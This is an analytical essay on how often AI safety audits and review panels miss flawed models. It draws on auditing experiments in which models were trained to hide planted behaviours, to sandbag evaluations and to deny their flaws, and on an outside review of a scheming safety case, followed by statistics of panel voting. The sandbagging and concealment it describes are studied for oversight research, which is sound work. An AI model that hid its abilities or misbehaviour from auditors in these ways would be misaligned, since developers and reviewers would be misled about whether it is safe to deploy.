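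Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, reported in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to admit to it, which produced four versions of one base model per behaviour, or 56 models in all.

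The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the target model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58%. So even the best-equipped agent failed about 42% of the time, although it had been told that there was something to find.

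The target's training affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded with 51.3% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded with 22.2% of those that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger training. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a flaw that its developer did not intend. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a test based on only one kind of training could create false confidence.

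Auditors did worst when another team was trying to beat them. The UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which ones. It classified one of the five correctly, fewer than the two or three that coin tosses would get right on average. It suspected all three harmless models and was willing to deploy only one model, which was a sandbagger.

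In an easier trial game beforehand, where the opposing team made only a token effort, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and cleared all three harmless ones. Taylor and colleagues rightly say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. But the main game shows that a favourable verdict can be wrong even after competent people have spent weeks of working time on it, since following the auditors' single recommendation would have meant releasing a model that was hiding what it could do.

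### How much more access helps

Outside reviewers often ask for more access, and the sandbagging game gives some support for it. In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models themselves. They correctly identified the sandbagger they had wanted to deploy and stopped suspecting one of the harmless models. But they also became less sure about the other sandbagger, which they had rightly suspected before. Their final score was two out of five, and one of the two models they no longer suspected was a sandbagger.

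Lack of time was part of the problem, because the auditors could not try their best new method on every model and task. Later analysis indicated that the method would probably have caught the second sandbagger as well, but this analysis was done after the answers were known, and Taylor and colleagues do not count it as a success. The method also improved the performance of some harmless models, so it would not have removed all the false alarms.

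*AuditBench* found mixed results from tools that let the agent look at or alter the model's internal workings, which outsiders usually cannot do. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than with ordinary conversation. The three best tools in the study needed no access to the internals.

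Sheshadri and colleagues found that good tools often failed to help, partly because the agent neglected them. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have asked the model to continue a piece of plain text, it never did. Misleading results from other tools also distracted it from questions that would have worked. A tool meant to make models more honest led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate dropped from 35.5% to 22.3%. At other times the agent had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Summaries of conversations with one model described its growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the agent mistook this for a tendency to flatter people.

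Human experts may use their tools better than a small AI model does. Still, a reader who is told that reviewers had deep access to a system should lower their estimate of the false-pass rate only slightly. The reader would learn much more from knowing what the reviewers did with the access, how long they had, and whether they had ever caught a known flaw by the same method.

### Rare and subtle flaws

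Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report cited two of these experiments, the game by Marks and colleagues and the automated audits, as evidence that the company's own checks would detect a misaligned model. METR's review said the strength of this evidence "may be overstated". METR was not surprised that auditors, especially those who could see the training data, had caught behaviours that were "broad, common, easily-triggered and surprising". It questioned whether Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated forms of misalignment, on which the experiments provided little evidence. METR thought this very unlikely to change the report's conclusion about Claude Opus 4, so it classed the issue as minor.

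Auditors can easily miss rare flaws. If a hypothetical model misbehaves in one conversation out of ten, an auditor who holds 50 conversations with it has a 99.5% chance of seeing the behaviour. If it misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor who holds 1,000 conversations will still miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, even though a model with millions of users would show it every day. Auditors can improve their chances if they guess well which situations will trigger the behaviour.

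In a small-scale example from *AuditBench*, the default agent recognised models with an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The same agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs, but in 15 of 16 when it had either of two better tools.

A post on Redwood Research's blog takes the objection further. It describes two ways for a developer to show that its tests would catch a misaligned model. The developer can check whether the model is capable of fooling the tests, or plant bad behaviours in similar models and see whether the tests find them. The post argues that neither kind of evidence, as developers currently produce it, gives strong support. All the experiments above are of the second kind.

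There is also some evidence from a released model with no planted flaws. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. METR knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more of the same kind. So the developer's assessment does miss some flaws, but the miss rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many there were to find.

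### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

The same limitation applies to a detailed review listed among the papers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

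Six reviewers, including Robin Bloomfield, applied Assurance 2.0 to the safety case, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the case separately and listed their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case was inadequate. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural tendency to look for confirmation.

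The reviewers challenged the first step directly by pointing out that people have caused enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. The reviewers also found that DeepMind had very little evidence for its premise that humans under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, only a short paragraph about how companies have generally prevented sabotage by their staff.

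These examples show that ordinary controls sometimes let through a very damaging change that nobody was trying to hide. They are good evidence but not decisive. Both were accidents, and a model that deliberately caused damage might have to get past people who were watching for exactly that. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion for financial harm.

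On the second step, the reviewers weighed the test results using the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio, but they gave verbal grades because they thought the inputs were too subjective to publish as numbers. The results gave "moderate" support to the claim that the model does not reliably match the stealth of top humans on DeepMind's own tasks. They gave only "weak" support to the claim that it lacks the ability in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The grades for situational awareness were the same.

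The review leaves a much narrower claim than DeepMind's original one. The original case did not define severe harm or make clear whether it covered the model alone or the model with tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by some DeepMind teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case apparently covered only severe harm from misalignment, and it was unclear whether this included harm from mistakes or from a human misusing a scheming model. It also had no account of what would invalidate it, even though it depends on the model lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to improve. A reader who accepts the criticisms can conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on a particular set of tests, but not much about whether a team at Google could safely rely on it.

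Some of these points extend objections that DeepMind had raised itself, so not all of them count as flaws it missed. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research, and they applied the stricter standard that suits a decision. They praise the case as unusually explicit and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. Their review also doesn't show that the model was dangerous. But part-time outsiders, working mostly from published documents, found serious objections to both steps of the argument. If a developer's own staff can leave such objections unanswered in one of the clearest public safety cases, a favourable internal verdict should not count for much by itself.

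### Which way the figures mislead

Most of these sources differ from a real safety review in some ways that raise the miss rate and others that lower it. The differences in the test with overt saboteurs probably only lower it, which makes auditors look better than they are.

| Evidence | Share missed | Why a real safety review might miss less | Why it might miss more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, individual errors | 67–75% | Unpaid referees could stop once they had found enough to reject the paper | The errors were all there in the paper for a careful reader to find |
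| Peer review, verdicts | 8–42% | The figure includes referees who asked for major revisions | Each paper had nine major errors |
| *AuditBench* | 42% with the best tool, 64.5% with conversation alone | A small AI model did the auditing, on a limited budget | The agent knew there was a flaw and had ten guesses |
| Sandbagging game | One of two bad models in each phase | An opposing team had designed the models to beat the auditors | The auditors knew which kind of fault to look for |
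| Overt saboteurs | None of three | | The models had no training in concealment |

The table omits the review of DeepMind's case because it has no miss rate. That review probably makes outside review look better than it usually is, because the reviewers set out to find fault and spent four person-months on it, which is a lot of time for a company in a hurry to release a model.

Nobody can turn this table into a defensible range for safety reviews in general, mainly because the miss rate depends at least as much on the flaw as on the reviewer, and no one knows what mixture of flaws real systems have. A favourable verdict from a good audit is decent evidence against an open saboteur. For a flaw that a model conceals well or that rarely shows itself, a miss rate of half or more seems quite plausible. The 40% in the running example is therefore not a harsh assumption. The range of 20% to 70%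 used earlier is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

The experiments are more useful for judging claims that a review is very reliable. A reviewer would need to catch 32 planted flaws in a row to show with 95% confidence that they meet the earlier standard of missing at most one unsafe system in eleven, and the flaws would have to resemble real ones. The stricter standard of one in 111 would require catching about 330 in a row, while the best record in these experiments is three.

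## How much does a larger panel add?

A single reviewer is unlikely to prove that they miss only one unsafe system in 111, but several ordinary reviewers together might reach that standard. If each passes 40% of unsafe systems and all must approve, three reviewers would let through about one unsafe system in 16, and six about one in 244. These figures, like all the panel calculations below, assume that the reviewers' errors are statistically independent. Real reviewers often share evidence and blind spots, so the results are optimistic.

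### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for larger panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of it. The theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other, and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and this probability approaches certainty.

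If each voter is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three members of a panel are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time. With eleven voters, this rises to 92%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the right answer, and the wrong answer is less likely to get a majority in a long series of tosses than in a short one.

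When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 30% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 22% of the time, and among eleven only 8%.

A safety panel is in this second situation, which is easy to overlook because a reviewer's overall accuracy can look excellent. If 90% of systems are safe, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time but wrong about every unsafe system. The reviewer's accuracy on unsafe systems is what matters here. A later version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore requires jurors to be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent.

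A miss rate of 70% is quite plausible for a well-hidden flaw. A reviewer with that miss rate who also approves every safe system would be right 93% of the time in the running example. But enlarging a panel of such reviewers would make it worse at catching unsafe systems, because a majority of three would pass 78% of them and a majority of eleven would pass 92%.

When reviewers are not equally accurate, adding more can also make the majority verdict less reliable. If one reviewer is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only about 82% of the time, so the decision-maker would do better to rely on the first reviewer alone.

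### Majority or unanimity

Condorcet's theorem is about majority votes, but a safety panel can use any decision rule, and the choice of rule matters at least as much as the number of reviewers. In the running example, one approval lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 10% to 4.3%. If all three members of a panel approve, it falls to about 0.7%. If the reader knows only that at least two of the three approved, it falls to about 3.8%, barely lower than with one reviewer.

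Adding reviewers does little to fix this. Approval by a majority of eleven reviewers still leaves a 2.7% probability that the system is unsafe, while approval by both members of a panel of two leaves only 1.7%. In this example, reviewers never reject a safe system, so a single rejection proves that the system is unsafe, but under majority rule the other reviewers can outvote it.

Real reviewers also raise false alarms, so a rule requiring unanimous approval rejects more safe systems as the panel grows. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of safe systems, a panel of three approves a safe system 73% of the time (0.9³), and a panel of ten only 35% of the time. The table compares several rules, assuming the same 10% rate.

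| Rule for approval | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Probability unsafe after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 90% | 4.7% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 97% | 3.9% |
| All of three | 6.4% | 73% | 1.0% |
| At least eight of ten | 1.2% | 93% | 0.15% |
| All of ten | 0.01% | 35% | 0.003% |

Approval from a unanimous panel of ten gives extremely strong reassurance. But the panel would block 586 of the 900 safe systems in every 1,000, and a developer would soon look for a way around it. Requiring eight approvals out of ten seems much more useful, because it passes more safe systems and fewer unsafe ones than a unanimous panel of three. The main benefit of a larger panel is that it can tolerate a few mistaken objections and still be strict. Enlarging a panel that decides by simple majority brings much less of this benefit.

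### What a split vote means

A panel of three that decides by majority can approve a system by three votes to none or by two to one. With the same 10% false-alarm rate, a unanimous approval leaves a 1.0% probability that the system is unsafe. In a batch of 1,000 systems, two-to-one approvals would go to 219 safe systems and 29 unsafe ones, so a split approval raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 10% to about 11.6%.

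Each approval divides the odds that the system is unsafe by 2.25 (90% divided by 40%), while each rejection multiplies them by 6 (60% divided by 10%). Two approvals divide the odds by about 5, so they do not quite cancel one rejection. Without knowing the approval rule, the number of reviewers and the dissents, a reader who hears that "the panel approved" can't tell whether to feel much safer or slightly less safe.

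Counting votes is also a poor way to handle an objection that others can check. If one reviewer has got a model to do something dangerous, it hardly matters that two colleagues tried and failed. A better procedure would investigate any dissent and block the system only if the objection is confirmed. This would remove many of the false alarms that count against requiring unanimity, though the investigators would sometimes pass an unsafe system too.

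### Estimating how many problems nobody found

Reviewers usually produce a list of problems as well as a verdict, and comparing two reviewers' lists can give an estimate of how many problems both missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife research. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, they infer that the first batch was about a third of the population. In a review, a problem on both lists corresponds to an animal caught twice.

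The basic formula, which statisticians call the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, is:

estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) ÷ number in common

If one reviewer lists 12 problems and another lists 10, with 4 in common, the first reviewer found 40% of the second's problems. If she also found 40% of all the problems, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4, or 30. Together they found 12 + 10 − 4, or 18, so an estimated 12 problems remain that neither has seen. The estimated miss rates are 60% for the first reviewer and 67% for the second, who found 4 of the first's 12. These estimates don't require planted flaws.

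*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces how software engineers took up the idea. In 1972 Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and measuring what share testers found. Critics replied that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones, an objection that also applies to planted flaws in AI models. Basin then suggested using two testers and treating the defects found by the first as the marked animals. Eick and colleagues later applied the method to inspections, in which several people search a design document for defects.

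The formula works only if both reviewers examine the same fixed set of problems, search independently, and are equally likely to find every problem. The last condition is the least realistic. When some problems are obvious and others obscure, both reviewers find the obvious ones, their lists overlap heavily, and the estimate is too low. Suppose a system has ten obvious problems, each of which a reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 obscure ones, each of which a reviewer finds 10% of the time. On average, each list would have ten entries, with between six and seven in common, and the formula would put the total at about 15 instead of 30. The reviewers would think they had found nearly all the problems when they had missed more than half.

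The estimate will instead be far too high if one reviewer examines only the test results and the other only the security arrangements, because their lists will barely overlap. Mistaken complaints also raise the estimate, because two reviewers will seldom make the same one. Chance matters a good deal too when the lists are short. If the lists of 12 and 10 had three problems in common, the estimate would be 40, and if they had six it would be 20.

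In practice the estimates tend to be too low. Briand and colleagues tested six versions of the method on data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995, in which software professionals inspected requirements documents with a known number of defects. For each document, the researchers formed every possible team of a given size and compared its estimate with the known number. The typical estimate was too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions, which allow some defects to be harder to find than others, had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions and that this leads to underestimates.

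The estimate from two safety reviews is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess. If two careful reviewers of the same material find few of the same problems, there are probably many more to find. Heavy overlap may mean that few problems remain or that both reviewers found the easy ones. The method also doesn't account for severity, so it can't show whether one of the 12 missing problems is catastrophic.

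The method requires reviewers to write their lists before they see each other's. The six outsiders who examined Google DeepMind's safety case began this way, so they could in principle have made the calculation. METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review in 2025, so any overlap between those two reviews would be little help in estimating what both had missed.

### Would a second panel reach the same verdict?

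NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested whether a second panel would agree with the first. In 2014 the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, each with at least three reviewers and an area chair to oversee the reviews. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report the results for 166 papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

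The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with about 35% if they had accepted the same share at random. Again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different with a different committee. The committees agreed least on which papers to select for special presentation, picking 29 and 25 with only three in common.

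Comparing reviewers' agreement with chance is important in safety reviews, where approval may be the usual result. Two reviewers who each approve 94% of systems at random will agree 89% of the time. A high rate of agreement between a developer's reviewers is therefore weak evidence that any of them can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.

Safety panels would probably disagree less than the reviewers in these experiments did. The papers were competing for a limited number of places, and many were borderline. Taste also played a large part. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in scores, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Taste matters much less in judging whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, although it may matter as much in judging whether the resulting risk counts as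 "low".

Some of the disagreements did concern matters of fact. In 2021, one committee sometimes found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers generally accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw". They rejected four papers on that ground, even though a full committee had wanted to accept them. Two more papers had a flaw that only one committee considered fatal, and the organisers accepted them on conditions the committees worked out together. This is close to the procedure suggested above for dissents, because the decision depended on the content of the objection rather than on how many people made it.

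The two committees also reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 papers. Someone who read only one committee's reports on such a paper would have seen no sign that the decision was in doubt. A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation for independent reviewers suggests, at least when the standard is as loose as "good enough for this conference".

The committees also flagged papers that might raise ethical concerns. One flagged 23, the other 22, and only three papers were on both lists. The capture formula would put the total at about 169, but that estimate isn't credible. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the poor overlap to reviewers' uncertainty about what they were supposed to flag, so the lists were not two samples from one well-defined set of problems. Safety reviewers would need to agree on what counts as a problem before anyone compared their lists.

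Even perfect agreement would not prove that a panel was right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that judged papers by the number of references would agree and still choose badly. They checked how often the reviewed papers had been cited seven years later, and found that reviewers' scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones, though they acknowledge that citations are a crude measure of quality. Identifying poor candidates is the more useful skill for safety, since a review is meant to stop bad systems, but it may be harder with AI models because an unsafe one might try to look safe.

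### Polling experts in rounds

Experts can also combine their judgements without a vote or an open discussion. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, a facilitator collects anonymous estimates over several rounds and averages the final ones. Barrett and colleagues adapted this method for their panel of language models. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, explain that anonymity makes it easier for people to change their minds without losing face and harder for a dominant person to sway the group.

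The evidence for Delphi panels is fairly encouraging. Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which the panels did better than a simple average of answers from people who never interacted, two in which they did worse and two in which they tied. Delphi panels did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and tied in one. But an earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent advantage over other structured ways of consulting a group, so the benefit may come from structure itself.

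Two experiments found no clear difference in accuracy between larger and smaller panels. One compared panels of five, seven, nine and eleven people, and the other compared three, seven and eleven. Rowe and Wright recommend between five and 20 experts with varied knowledge, and two or three rounds.

What the facilitator passes on between rounds seems to matter more. In several experiments, telling people the group's average helped no more than asking them again, and may have done harm. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some people the group's average, others the reasons behind the estimates, and others nothing. People who saw reasons changed their answers less often, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. A safety panel is therefore likely to gain more from circulating its members' arguments than from circulating only their scores.

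Most of this research used students and simplified versions of the method. Some studies asked for facts that participants could only guess at, such as the diameter of Jupiter. In one study, specialists became more accurate over the rounds on questions within their field and less accurate on questions outside it. This is a worry for reviews of advanced AI because nobody has much experience predicting AI catastrophes, so a panel could reach a confident consensus when all its members are outside their field.

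The method also deliberately sacrifices some independence, because each expert sees the others' answers after the first round. If five experts start with estimates between 1% and 30% and finish close to 5%, a reader should not count the final figures as five separate opinions. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts have good reasons to differ. They also recommend giving every expert equal weight. With human experts, Barrett and colleagues' rule of favouring the steadiest answers would reward anyone who ignored the arguments.

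The spread of the answers may itself be informative. In Barrett and colleagues' forecasting test, the panel tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If human safety reviewers behave similarly, a panel that publishes only its average leaves out a useful warning. The first-round estimates would then be the most useful to readers, because the experts make them before they can influence each other.

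## What if the reviewers share the same evidence and blind spots?

Reviewers often miss the same flaw for the same reason, and a panel's approval is then much weaker evidence than the number of reviewers suggests. Suppose the developer in the running example gives every reviewer the same documents and test results. In 20% of unsafe cases, nothing in that evidence reveals the flaw, so everybody approves. In the other 80%, each reviewer misses the flaw 25% of the time, independently of the others. A single reviewer still passes 40% of unsafe systems (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), so one approval lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 10% to 4.3%, as before.

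A second reviewer who shares the first one's evidence and blind spots adds less assurance than an independent one would. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe, and 20 of those have a flaw that the evidence does not reveal. The first reviewer passes these 20 and another 20 of the remaining 80. The second would catch 60 of the 100 unsafe systems if she reviewed them all, but she catches only 15 of the 40 that the first reviewer passed. After three approvals, about 21 unsafe systems remain alongside the 900 safe ones, so the probability that an approved system is unsafe is about 2.3%. With three independent reviewers, it would be 0.7%. The 20 systems with hidden flaws will pass however many reviewers the developer adds, so the probability cannot fall below 20 in 920, or about 2.2%.

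Reviewers can also make the same mistakes without sharing any evidence, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each reviewer again misses 40% of flaws on average, but two reviewers will both miss a flaw 25% of the time, compared with 16% if their errors were independent. This is because most of the flaws the first reviewer misses are hard ones, which the second is also likely to miss.

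| Unanimous approvals | Independent errors | Some flaws hidden from everyone | Some flaws harder than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 2.2% | 0.16% |

The table gives the probability that the system is unsafe after each number of approvals. Two approvals lower this probability equally whether some flaws are hidden from all reviewers or just hard to find. Ten approvals lower it much further if those flaws are hard to find, but barely further if they are hidden.

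### Averaging numerical estimates

Experts sometimes give numbers instead of verdicts, and a decision-maker averages them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all the experts are equally accurate and every pair of experts has the same correlation between their errors, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of *n* estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

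equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, the usual measure of how far the average tends to fall from the true value. If one expert's variance is σ², the average of *n* independent experts has a variance of σ²/n. A correlation of r between their errors multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1) × r, because averaging cancels out the experts' individual errors but leaves the errors they share.

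With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. The second expert adds about half as much as the first, and the tenth adds about a twentieth as much.

The formula describes how close an average of estimates comes to a true number, such as the chance of an accident per year. It does not give the probability that a system is unsafe when every reviewer has approved it. In the example with hidden flaws, the correlation between two reviewers' errors on unsafe systems is 0.375, so by the formula even an enormous panel would count as 2.7 independent reviewers. Approval from 2.7 independent reviewers would leave a probability of just under 1% that the system is unsafe, less than half the true minimum of 2.2%. The example with easy and hard flaws has the same correlation but no minimum. The correlation between pairs of reviewers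 therefore does not determine how often all of them miss a flaw, which is what a reader needs to know when verdicts are yes-or-no.

### When unanimity is suspicious

In the examples so far, an extra approval may be useless but never does any harm. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes cases where further agreement makes a conclusion less likely to be true. One is a police line-up in which several witnesses, one after another, pick out the suspect. Drawing on an experiment with staged crimes, Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. They also assume a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, in which case each witness has a 90% chance of picking him whether he is guilty or not.

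If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, one identification raises it to 79%, and three unanimous ones raise it to 94%, the highest it gets. It falls to 58% with ten unanimous witnesses and 52% with thirteen. In a fair line-up with a guilty suspect, ten witnesses would all pick him only about once in 700 times, whereas in a biased line-up they would all pick the suspect about a third of the time. If all ten witnesses pick the suspect, the line-up was therefore probably biased.

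Even if the bias affects only one line-up in 10,000, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten provide weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues point out that under ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to convict.

This effect occurs only if a shared failure produces agreement more reliably than the truth does (90% against 52% in the line-up). The running example does not meet that condition, because safe systems always pass. It is more like another case in the same paper, in which a computer repeatedly tests whether a number is prime. A prime always passes, and each run wrongly accepts other numbers at most a quarter of the time, so repeating the test many times should almost eliminate errors. But after a month there is a chance of about 2.6 in ten trillion that a memory error has made the program accept every number, and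 more repetitions cannot reduce the risk below that.

A safety panel could meet the condition if competent reviewers often raise false alarms. Suppose reviewers normally approve 80% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, but in 5% of reviews the evidence is so one-sided that everyone approves whether or not the system is safe. If the probability that the system is unsafe starts at 10%, five unanimous approvals lower it to 1.8%. With ten it is 3.5%, and with twenty it is 8.4%.

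Few developers recruit twenty reviewers, so the reversal probably matters little in practice. Gunn and colleagues' analysis also implies that confidence will eventually rise again if a biased review still distinguishes slightly between safe and unsafe systems. The more useful lesson is that if a large panel is unanimous on a difficult question that normally divides experts, a reader should ask how the developer chose the evidence before giving weight to the votes. Requiring a dissent, as the Jewish court did, would not work well for safety reviews because a developer could easily arrange a token one.

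### Programs that fail together

Engineers sometimes protect a critical system by running several programs that do the same job and taking a majority vote. This works best if programmers who work separately make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is still one of the clearest tests of that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases.

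They then ran a million more tests on each program in 1984, using a thoroughly checked program as the reference. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was correct more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests, a tenth as many. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

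One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and on every one of those tests a program from Irvine failed too. Independent failures would probably not have coincided even once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis all the shared faults appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the computer works to limited precision. Others checked for only one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several.

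The experiment was limited because the programs were short, they all solved one problem, and most of the programmers had worked for less than a year outside their degrees. Supporters of the method also criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. But the main conclusion was modest, since it allowed that running several programs may still help, though less than we would expect if the programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

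One of Knight and Leveson's possible explanations is that compilers and acceptance tests remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the inherently difficult ones, which several programmers are likely to share. If an AI developer's staff likewise correct the easy problems before outside reviewers arrive, the remaining ones will be those that people tend to miss. The reviewers may then do worse than their record on a random sample of flaws would suggest, even if they have never spoken to anyone at the company.

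### Two lines of evidence

Another remedy is to vary the evidence as well as the people. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled two separate arguments for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 times it has to act. The first relies on 4,602 tests without a failure, and could mislead if the method for deciding whether each test result is correct (the "oracle") is faulty. The second is a proof that the software meets its specification, and could mislead if the specification is wrong.

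In one example, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is less doubt than either argument leaves alone, but more than the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent.

Combining two arguments helps less when they tend to fail together. In another example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, but the chance that both are wrong is 10%, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The proof alone leaves 12% doubt, the tests alone leave 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%, so the proof adds very little to the tests. With independent errors, the same formula would give a combined doubt of about 3.2%.

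In the model, a favourable second argument can even lower confidence. With one set of assumptions, successful tests alone give 99.96% confidence in the claim, and adding a successful proof reduces this to 96.7%. The model assumes that a wrong specification always lets the proof succeed, whereas a correct one would usually expose some imperfection. The proof's success therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to 3.7%, and a wrong specification counts against the system. As in the biased line-up, the favourable result is more probable if something has gone wrong. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the figures behind this example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce the effect. Related doubts reduce the benefit of a second argument even without such unusual assumptions, so that finding matters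 more to readers of safety reviews.

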